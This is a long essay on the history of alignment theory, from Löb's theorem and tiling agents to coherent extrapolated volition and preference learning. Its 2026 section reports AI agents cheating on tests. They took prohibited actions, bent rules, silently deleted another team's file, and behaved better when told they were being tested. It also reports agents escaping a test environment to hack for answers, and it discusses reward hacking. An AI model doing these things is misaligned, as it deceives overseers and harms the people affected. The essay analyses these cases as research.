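In other words, P is certain about its own probabilities to any finite precision, though not always about their exact values. A variant of the liar paradox shows how P can be wrong about an exact value. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were 0.7, P would be certain that P(G) was below 0.8, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1 rather than 0.7. The same argument rules out every other value below 1, so P(G) = 1. G is therefore false, even though P is certain of it. But P is also certain that P(G) is above 0.999, and above any other number less than 1, so its error about P(G) is smaller than any positive number one could name.

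This was progress on self-reference, because the corresponding rule for ordinary truth leads to a contradiction. It's less useful for building anything, since the theorem shows that a suitable P exists but gives no practical way to compute it. It also doesn't cover how an agent with those beliefs should choose its actions or its successors.

An agent that can run on a computer also has to be uncertain about mathematics it hasn't worked out. For example, it might bet on a distant digit of π without computing it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, since it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, however long the proof takes to find. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor addressed this in *Logical Induction* (2016).

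Their method works like a betting market. Each day an algorithm sets prices for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays one dollar if its statement is true, so its price serves as a probability. The prices must be set so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard and shows that many other properties follow. For example, if no efficient strategy finds a pattern in the digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents long before anyone computes the digit. The algorithm also comes to trust its own future probabilities. As Payor summarises the result, it learns to predict that they will agree with its present ones, and if it learns that its future self gives an event probability *p*, it moves toward *p* too.

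These guarantees hold in the limit, as the number of days goes to infinity. The prices may be badly wrong for any finite stretch, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The result is a theory of belief, so an agent would also need a separate theory of action. It probably has more value outside the original problem than any other result from this period, but it didn't show that a self-modifying agent would keep its goals.

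### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, has since led an attempt that drops proofs altogether. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its own later self. The paper gives what it calls mathematical sketches of tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability.

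These agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. The theory suits these agents because it gives them less reason to restrict their own future choices.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. If rewards depend only on the agent's behaviour, not on how it thinks, then self-modification can't gain it anything, since it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. Demski and colleagues prove this in a few lines and say the result isn't very satisfying. The agent never has to trust a later decision, because it has already made them all. The result therefore violates the Vingean principle, named by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff after the novelist Vernor Vinge, that a useful theorem must allow for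 a successor whose actions the agent can't predict.

The other version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other press will be red with probability *q*, then red is worth 5*q* dollars and green is worth 10(1 − *q*). Red looks better whenever *q* is above two-thirds, even though green both times is the best plan, so the agent would have a good reason to rewrite itself.

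The paper's main theorem therefore assumes that such traps are absent. Suppose the agent is considering an action that forces its later self to respond to some situation in a particular way. The argument that this gains nothing runs as follows:

1. The forced response is worth exactly as much as the same response would be if the later self made it freely.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of a present action and a later response.
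3. Leaving the later self to pick its half of that combination is worth at least as much as fixing it now.
4. The later self's usual way of deciding picks the same response.
5. The agent knows that it will decide in its usual way, so the best ordinary action is at least as good as the self-modification.

The agent doesn't need to know which response its later self will choose, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle. But the third step comes close to violating it, because the agent must know how good the later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

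The theorem also covers only modifications that change the agent's response to a single situation and don't force it to modify itself further. That leaves out the long chains of redesign that a seed AI would go through, which motivated the problem. Demski and colleagues think it should be possible to loosen this restriction a good deal, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time.

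They would like to build on logical induction to make the agent's self-knowledge more realistic, but it doesn't fit well with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Size is also a problem, because the agent needs to consider the different states its beliefs might be in, but a sentence listing all its current probabilities is much longer than any sentence it has yet assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with the size problem, but other problems remain.

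Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. In a second paper by Demski, any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, so self-modification is no longer a special kind of action whose effects are certain. He regards this as an incremental improvement. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the chess-move assumption. It argues that if the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε, and that under suitable conditions the error averages out to zero as the agent learns. Those conditions include either further assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations relate to each other or a commitment to keep exploring.

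Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice. In his profile for MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, Demski refers to "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another. Hardly anyone else is working on these problems. In 2024 he wrote that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so.

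### Whether it was the right problem

Critics of the work on Löb's theorem pointed out that programmers routinely prove facts about programs. No method can do this for every program, but the cases where methods fail rarely come up in practice. One critic suggested that the AI could require a proof that each rewrite is safe. A defender replied that MIRI's work starts from that strategy. The obstacle appears when a rewrite would replace the part of the AI that checks the proofs. A designer could avoid the obstacle by never letting the AI change that part. Some researchers would accept this restriction, though it rules out full self-redesign.

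Others doubted that an AI would need proofs, since people change their habits and opinions without them. Defenders of proofs replied that a mind making a billion changes to itself by ordinary reasoning would probably end up with very different values, or else realise that it couldn't be confident enough and make far fewer changes. This reply is strong if AI improves through an enormous number of separate rewrites, but weak if it improves through a few large steps that people can inspect.

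Modern AI makes the objection much stronger. Developers train a system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody writes down its axioms or its goal. The system doesn't act only on proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't limit which successors it could approve. When developers want a better system, they usually train another one rather than have the old one edit its own code. On this view, the obstacle applies only to a design that nobody built. Demski partly agrees. He has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because he thinks that results about probabilities can be strong enough and that maximising expected value describes an agent better.

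He still thinks the wider problem matters. An AI that can't justify trusting its later self may have a motive to modify itself, and it might remove its safeguards when it does. Even if its makers don't intend to let it modify itself, they are relying on it never getting the chance. They also can't rule out that a trained system, whose workings they don't understand, contains something with its own views on self-improvement. People who rely on a more capable AI are in the same position as the parent in the proofs, because they must decide whether to trust a system whose actions they can't predict.

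This is a convincing case that the question matters for trained systems, but it doesn't show that the theorems help answer it. The theorems are about whether an agent with a known goal and decision rule would keep them, and nobody can specify either for a trained system. The 2004 ranking relied on the same condition, because the invariant it described as straightforward to maintain was a "well-specified" one.

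The problem had a precise statement by 2013 and solutions on paper, under strong assumptions, by 2026, but no one has a method that can be trusted. Yudkowsky may still have been right to rank it as the easiest of the three problems on his list, since the other two are also unsolved, but he was wrong to call it straightforward. Very few researchers worked on it, which explains some of the delay. It doesn't explain why he failed to expect the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, which was 49 years old in 2004 and comes up almost as soon as one tries to write out the proof. He probably had not yet tried, and was relying on the informal argument that an AI would want to keep its goals.

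## Giving an AI human values: a written design expected, learning from data delivered

An AI that keeps its goal each time it rewrites itself still needs a good goal to begin with. Yudkowsky considered choosing the goal harder than preserving it, and in 2004 he expected the choice to require a carefully designed procedure. In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had proposed that machines should learn their values from people's reactions. Developers ended up doing something much closer to Hibbard's proposal. Researchers still disagree about whether this solved any part of the problem that worried Yudkowsky.

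### Why a list of principles would not do

Many early proposals for AI morality consisted of a few principles, in the manner of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Yudkowsky explained the trouble with a sum. Suppose that how good a person finds an outcome *x* is

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …

with a term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Even if programmers could copy the first ten terms into an AI, it would give no weight to U₁₁ or anything after it. If liberty is one of the missing terms, the AI will give up any amount of liberty for the slightest gain in safety. Yudkowsky doubted that programmers would get even that far. A principle stated in words has its usual meaning only to a listener who already shares most of human psychology.

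Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), made the same point with an imaginary device called an Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You can keep adding conditions, but you also care about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else that you won't think to mention. He concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

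Training an AI on a simple signal seemed to have the same flaw. In the 2004 example of an AI trained to make people smile, smiles go together with happiness as long as the AI can get them only by pleasing people. Once it can manufacture tiny smiley faces, it can get smiles without making anyone happy.

Yudkowsky still believed, as he had in 2001, that faster computers would make AI easier to build but would not make Friendliness easier to achieve. "More computing power helps not at all on FAI", he wrote, meaning Friendly AI.

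### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky himself proposed having the AI work out what people want. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this Fred's volition. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to everyone. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed.

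Yudkowsky named three things that make such a prediction less reliable. A volition has "spread" when it is unpredictable, "muddle" when it contradicts itself, and "distance" when its owner would find it hard to accept or even to understand. A strong, consistent wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the AI would not measure agreement by counting votes. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

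CEV was only supposed to be a starting point. The AI would use it to ask what program humanity wanted to run, and the answer might replace CEV. The programmers would therefore not have to get everything right the first time, but they would still need a starting procedure good enough to answer extremely complex questions. While finishing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that even his rules for weighing agreement might not belong in that procedure.

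Under CEV, the AI would get human values from people, perhaps from a complete readout of their brains, so nobody would have to write them down. But Yudkowsky had not written the procedure CEV needed to turn this information into a volition. He described the central calculation as "something complicated", called his three measures ad hoc, and said that for all he knew he might scrap CEV in 2005.

### Hibbard's case for learning

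Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) had also rejected Asimov's laws. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build what these machines had learned into a much more intelligent machine as its emotions, so that human happiness reinforced its behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. He saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model.

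In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003), Hibbard complained that SIAI's theory relied on words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. He also noted that only a superintelligence could work out what SIAI meant by Friendliness, and that until one existed, SIAI left the programmers to choose the AI's values. He expected companies to choose profit and governments to choose power unless the public forced them to do otherwise.

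Yudkowsky replied within a day and called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses and computations the AI could perform. It would also have to specify how to teach the AI, which he couldn't yet do. He was less worried about selfish programmers, because he thought anyone who failed to understand Friendliness would also fail to make an AI serve selfish ends. He was more worried about such people having large computers, because Friendliness "cannot be brute-forced".

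Hibbard answered that current or near-future machine learning could provide values based on happiness. He thought an AI could not start from a principle such as universal altruism, because it would understand the words only after a lot of reinforcement learning, and that learning needs values from the beginning.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky still disagreed after CEV was published. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard doubted that humanity's predicted wishes would ever converge. He also said the smiley-face example assumed a superintelligence much worse than ordinary people at telling humans from drawings. Yet Yudkowsky relied on his own AI to recognise when people were screaming.

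In June 2006 Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky said friendliness, and his explanation is much clearer than anything in the CEV essay. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiling person from a tiny smiley face, since any computer can tell that two images differ, but he thought the outcome depended on whether it would sort them into different categories.

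Suppose the training data labels three human smiles as good and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car as bad. "A person smiling" fits the labels, and so does "anything with the shape of a smile". The two rules give the same answers until the AI sees a smiley face. The new picture doesn't show which rule the programmers meant, so the AI must already have that information. Yudkowsky compared this to a story, possibly a legend, about an army neural network that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days. He wrote that "you cannot throw computing power at this problem", since even a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same examples.

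By then Hibbard wanted the AI to keep learning what happiness is, rather than use a fixed, built-in recogniser. Yudkowsky saw no important difference. Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his design had a serious fault, because the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but called it moot. The fault he admitted closely resembles the failure described in that argument, since in both cases a powerful system finds a way to score well that its designer didn't want.

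### How developers teach values now

Language models acquire their values in stages. In the first, pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. To predict what people will write about a broken promise, the network has to learn a lot about how people judge broken promises. It can learn this without anyone labeling anything as good or bad.

Pretraining produces knowledge of how people behave, including how they behave badly, so developers then train the model to act in a particular way. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method based on comparisons, which they tried on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI later used it to make language models follow instructions. People look at two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each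 response a score *r* so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If A is ahead by two points, the chance is about 88%. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score highly.

This closely resembles Hibbard's plan, in which one machine learns to recognise what people like and its judgments reinforce the behaviour of another. It also has the weakness that Yudkowsky described. The reward model only imitates human approval, and a language model trained hard enough against it will produce bad responses that get high scores. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. As they optimised harder against a smaller reward model, its score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first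 and then fell. Developers limit the damage by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which restrains the optimisation but doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

Written documents have since replaced many of the human comparisons. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a model drafts a response, criticises it using a written principle and revises it, and the developer trains the model on the revisions. A model then uses the principles to compare pairs of responses, and these comparisons train the reward model. OpenAI has published a similar document, the Model Spec, since 2024, and has trained models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 mostly explains why the company wants its model, Claude, to behave in certain ways. Claude helps write training examples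 based on it.

Developers also reward models for completing tasks whose results can be checked by code, such as fixing a program. This has made the models far more useful as agents, but it also trains them to pass the checks, which they can sometimes do without doing the task.

In 2004 a constitution for an AI would have looked like one of the lists of principles that Yudkowsky made fun of. It is full of words, like "honest" and "harmful", that no one has defined in terms of physics and computation. It works as well as it does because the model has already learned from human writing how people use those words. Language models learned language mainly by prediction, before most of their reinforcement learning, whereas Hibbard had expected a machine to understand language only after a lot of reinforcement learning.

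By 2023 the models' moral judgments were close to people's, at least in ordinary cases. Danica Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. Larger models had also generally done better on a test of moral judgment that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020.

Computing power did help, because bigger computers made it possible to train on much more data. Yudkowsky was right that a bigger network can't extract information that fifteen training pictures don't contain. But a network trained on a large share of everything people have written has plenty of evidence about which rule people would choose.

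### Barnett's claim and the replies

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, argued that value misspecification, one of the obstacles MIRI had expected, was mostly gone. Value misspecification is the difficulty of producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as a person can. One could now ask GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to judge an outcome. It would object to a plan that blew up the building with your mother inside, and it could also discuss the window and the dog. Barnett said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared about any of this.

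Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger replied that he had misread them. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and thought the hard part was making it care. Bensinger had published an essay in 2013 called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

In 2024 Yudkowsky explained the distinction in terms of information. Suppose a description of what people want takes 13,333 bits, a number he made up; he thought the true one was between a hundred and a billion. An AI that predicts people well has this information in its beliefs. His essay on wishes was about how much information the AI's preferences must contain, and left open how hard it would be to put it there. A con artist may understand very well what a victim wants without using that understanding to help the victim.

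The 2006 message to Hibbard supports Yudkowsky's account of what he had believed. In it, he said that a superintelligence could tell smiles from smiley faces but that this would not be enough, so the evidence that models understand people doesn't refute him.

But the same message also supports a version of Barnett's point. In 2006, a programmer had no way to give an AI the category "a happy person" as people understand it. Yudkowsky treated this as a reason to reject Hibbard's whole approach, and said this reasoning led to CEV. A programmer can now get a good approximation of the category from any leading language model, although this doesn't by itself put the category into an AI's preferences.

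Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, which is finding a goal that would be good for an AI to pursue, and inner alignment, which is getting the AI to pursue it. Barnett's narrower claim was that outer alignment looked easier than MIRI had suggested, which could be true however hard inner alignment is. Yudkowsky replied that even a perfect evaluator of outcomes might simplify only some approaches, and that these would still fail because nobody knows how to direct an AI toward any chosen goal.

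Others in the discussion thought that developers had begun to do that. One observed that models trained to follow instructions generally carry them out, which takes more than understanding them. Another commenter said that an AI has to understand human values before it can care about them, and that it had seemed any AI capable of understanding them would also be capable of killing everyone if it didn't care. But models came to understand human values while they were still fairly weak, so developers can use that understanding as a target for training. The commenter added that a model might reach the target by caring, by deceiving its trainers or in some more detached way.

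This is the best argument that the situation has improved since 2004. It doesn't depend on what anyone at MIRI meant, and the improvement gives developers time to practise on systems they can still correct.

A critic also asked Yudkowsky at what level of ability the trouble should start. The critic described a hypothetical model that is about as capable as a 99th-percentile person on long computer-based tasks and can pursue goals over several months. It carries out instructions as people intend, shows no blatant disobedience, and lets people shut it down or modify it. As a test, the critic asked whether such a model would contradict Yudkowsky's theory.

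### Models that break rules they understand

By 2026 AI agents were doing tasks long enough to provide some evidence. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI defined cheating as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five models tested cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

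The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes two cases that bear on the dispute. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. Both models had the relevant knowledge, but it didn't control what they did. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger were talking about this gap between knowledge and behaviour.

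Models differ enormously in how often this happens. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, giving the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. In one example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

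These are some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
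| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Even the models at the bottom could very probably explain why deleting another team's file is wrong. If so, the variation comes mostly from how developers trained the models to act, rather than from how well the models understand people. This fits the distinction between knowing human values and caring about them. It is also good news about caring, or at least about behaviour, because some developers have evidently found ways to greatly reduce the cheating.

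A model's low cheating rate may partly reflect its ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, then added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

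Fable 5.2 may have learned to behave well when someone is watching, or it may take the added line as a hint about what the user wants. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one very obvious trap, so it can't settle which explanation is right. In peralice's wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but Gray Swan found the same rate for both. How honest a model looks evidently depends a lot on which tasks the tester chooses.

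Cheating can also have consequences outside a test. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. It also mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour. This is a reason to care about small cheats in files and caches, even when they do little damage.

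The models of 2026 therefore fail the critic's test, which allowed no blatant disobedience, but they also don't look much like the AI in Yudkowsky's 2004 example. They usually do roughly what people mean, and when they cheat, they are mostly trying to complete a task that someone gave them. His example was about a much more powerful system, though, so the ordinary behaviour of today's models can't refute it.

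We also have fairly poor measurements of the point in dispute, whether AI does what people mean. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, point out that the major benchmarks measure only what AI can do. They propose measuring the distance between a request and the unspoken assumptions behind it. Counting cheating covers only part of that distance, since an agent can misunderstand a request without breaking any rule.

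### How far the problem has come

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was never stated precisely as a problem. Yudkowsky described it in what he called poetic terms, and specialists have never agreed on a formal definition they could use to tell whether a given program computes it. His essay was influential mostly because it explained why simpler goals fail.

The problem of getting an AI to judge outcomes about as well as people do has been solved in practice but not in theory. No accepted theory explains why a model's judgments match people's, or predicts where they will stop matching. A system more capable than people would search through outcomes unlike anything in the training data and choose whichever scored best, and a small difference between two scoring rules would matter most in that search. Specialists would not trust a present-day model's judgments as the target for such a system.

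Theory has progressed least on making an AI care about human values. The problem is only partly defined for trained networks, because researchers have no agreed test for which goals a network has and don't know whether "goal" is the right word for what it contains. They also have no theoretical solution. Developers have training methods that reduce cheating to 0.8% of runs on one set of tasks, but the people who wrote those tasks could tell when an agent cheated.

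The 2004 remark about computing power was thus wrong about the part of Friendly AI that involves modeling human values, but may still be right about the part that involves acting on them. More computing power, used on more text, gave developers a usable model of human values that nobody had to design, but it has not made AIs reliably act on those values. Google's results range from 8.0% to 62.8%, even though all the models come from one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world.

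## Early forecasts that the theory would come late

In May 2004, when Yudkowsky published his essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the Singularity Institute (SIAI) was raising money to pay him a subsistence salary. The first major pledge was $2,000. *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the institute's bulletin for supporters, said that the theory of Friendly AI "must be sufficiently complete before the project can responsibly begin". Over the next ten years a number of people, some of them on SIAI's side, argued that putting the theory first would fail, because the theory would take too long or because nobody could develop it so far in advance.

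### Theory before a design

Shane Legg made the clearest forecast in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in 2008. He had just finished a doctorate on machine superintelligence and co-founded DeepMind two years later. Legg thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. He also thought that anyone who tried to solve it "without having a concrete AGI design" would probably miss some important things.

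Yudkowsky replied that research on Friendliness already was research on AGI, and that it ruled out many designs as unstable. He said "do the right thing" was not a module that someone could add later. He had worked out a handful of basic problems that looked fatal to him, and he said people were trying to build AGI without understanding even those. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, added that there was no point in getting to AGI faster without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome.

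These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that Legg's forecast was wrong. He answered that SIAI was one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If SIAI was unlikely to finish first, its work was unlikely to affect the future. One reader replied that in that case "we're all doomed".

The order Legg predicted has held up. Companies have built AI systems with very broad abilities, but nobody has the theory. People still argue about whether these systems count as AGI, but the theory would have to arrive very soon to come first. Legg was less accurate about SIAI's influence, and his own career is a counterexample. Wei Dai (2025) writes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that Legg first encountered the idea of AGI at a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, and that an introduction by Yudkowsky to the investor Peter Thiel preceded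 DeepMind's founding.

His point about designs was also good. The work on Löb's theorem assumed an AI that acts only on proofs, which nobody built, and Yudkowsky did not foresee that training on text would give an AI a usable model of human values. The lack of a design explains why the early theory missed important things. But developers have now had concrete designs for years, and the theory is still missing. Researchers can read every number inside a language model but can't say what goals it has.

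Someone on SIAI's side later argued more strongly that the biggest problem in designing a Friendly AI was that nobody knew how to build an AI at all. They compared it to working out how to make a computer play chess before anyone knew how to build a computer. In the meantime, they said, researchers could define problems in decision theory and the foundations of ethics clearly enough for academics to work on them.

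The chess comparison is less discouraging than it sounds. In the late 1940s Alan Turing worked on a chess program that no existing computer could run, and he later played a game by following its rules by hand. The program's central idea of looking ahead through possible moves and replies remained useful for decades. But Turing had an exact definition of winning at chess, and nobody has a comparable definition of Friendliness.

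### Easier questions that nobody had answered

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) thought it was a mistake to estimate at all when human-level AI and uploading would arrive. He was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity by about 2045. Aaronson was not writing about Friendliness.

In Aaronson's field, people often know exactly what would solve a problem but have no idea how to find the solution. They learn to look for an easier question that probably needs an answer first, and to hedge when asked how long the original will take. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but for centuries even the greatest of them could not tell how far away the proof was. Aaronson added that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. If forced to guess, he would have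 said human-level AI was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. Powered flight had looked fifty years away or impossible both a century and five years before it was achieved. Michael Vassar said he could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

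Yudkowsky was right about AI, and Aaronson's guess now looks badly wrong. (In 2022 Aaronson went to work on AI safety at OpenAI.) The guess failed because training let developers build capable systems without first working out the prerequisites, such as what intelligence is or how people understand language. An alignment theory can't skip these questions, because its purpose is to answer them. Aaronson's reasoning therefore applies better to alignment theory than to the subject he was discussing. His warning about pursuing the wrong research goals may also apply, if proofs about AIs that rewrite their own code turn out not to matter.

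In 2010 a mathematician used Aaronson's post in an argument on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had started the year before. He put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a crucial part in building a Friendly AI at about one in a billion. He said that amateurs almost never make major scientific breakthroughs, and that AI researchers seemed to agree that AGI was far out of reach. He compared SIAI to an institute founded in the 1800s to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, whose members would have had very little chance of contributing decisively to the proof.

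Critics of the estimate pointed out that Yudkowsky planned to recruit a team, and that fewer than a thousand people had publicly said they meant to build a Friendly AI. If that group had even a 1% chance of producing one success, an average member's chance would be one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the mathematician's figure. So the estimate was much too low, but the comparison with Fermat was good. Nineteenth-century attempts to prove the theorem failed but produced mathematics that people still use, much as work on self-modifying agents led to logical induction.

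### Ten years to train a researcher

By this time Yudkowsky was giving longer estimates than in his early plans. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in a 2008 book, he warned that training researchers for the problem might take ten years. He expected that if someone suddenly offered a hundred million dollars in grants, scientists would rewrite their proposals to mention Friendly AI without becoming interested in it. He was not confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing human intelligence, and said he might switch jobs if somebody found a better technique. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from the same year, he called Friendly AI "technically difficult" and said that good intentions were easy to have.

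The ten years covered only the preparation, so people who began in 2008 would have been ready in 2018, with most of the research still to do. This was a far more realistic view of the work than the 2000 plan, but few people started the training.

Some supporters of the research were very pessimistic about its chances. One estimated that working on Friendly AI before uploading became possible would raise the chance of anyone ever solving it from about 3% to 5%, which could still be worth a great deal if the alternative was extinction. When a researcher at FHI said he disagreed with SIAI because Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time, someone questioned whether anyone at SIAI thought it was likely.

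Some of MIRI's supporters were less pessimistic. In the 2013 discussion *How Does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a defender of that estimate gave as the most basic reason for it that nobody else appeared to be doing similar work. This is weak evidence that the work will succeed, though it is a good reason to do it.

Daniel Dewey, who worked at FHI, drew lessons from the history of climate science in his slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion*. Two of the lessons are that part-time academic work can be critical early on and that the process "may take tens to hundreds of years". That range is too wide to be much use for planning, but unlike most of the early estimates, it comes from the history of a real field.

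### Karnofsky's doubts about an untested theory

Holden Karnofsky mainly questioned whether anyone should rely on the theory if it did arrive. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that he did not consider SIAI a strong opportunity for donors, though he was open to changing his mind and planned to attend its Singularity Summit.

He gave his full reasons in a long critique in May 2012. His first objection was that an AGI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would still be extraordinarily dangerous, since the theory behind it could easily contain a mistake. He also thought SIAI was neglecting the difference between an agent, which acts on its own conclusions, and a tool, which only reports them. Map software, for example, works out the best route but doesn't drive the car. Finally, he thought the scenario in which SIAI's work would matter was much more specific than it looked, because it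 required many separate things to be true.

Karnofsky gave no date for the theory, so his critique is hard to score as a forecast. He was partly right about tools, since the chatbots of the early 2020s mostly answered questions and gave researchers something fairly safe to experiment on. But companies then turned the same models into agents, because customers wanted work done for them. His first objection remains untested because nobody has finished a theory of Friendliness.

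In an email conversation published by MIRI (2014), Karnofsky recalled that many MIRI supporters had seemed unreasonable to him when they compared MIRI with the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed-net charity. He conceded that a supporter's detailed view of the problem might justifiably outweigh one of his general reasons for doubt. He had not reached such a view himself, so he was in effect asking MIRI to show its reasoning.

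### Wei Dai's case against the plan

Wei Dai had been arguing against SIAI's plan since 2004. In a message from that year, quoted in his 2025 post, he suggested that SIAI might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and preparing for intelligence amplification (technology that makes people smarter). He doesn't say in the quoted passage how long a theory of Friendliness would take.

Wei Dai came closer to a forecast in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013). He argued that philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction but have fully solved almost no significant problems. A Friendly AI would have to take a position on many of these problems, and might then impose its answers forever. He did not see how a team could be sure enough of all those answers. He was more afraid that Yudkowsky would come to believe wrong answers than that Yudkowsky would fail to find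 any.

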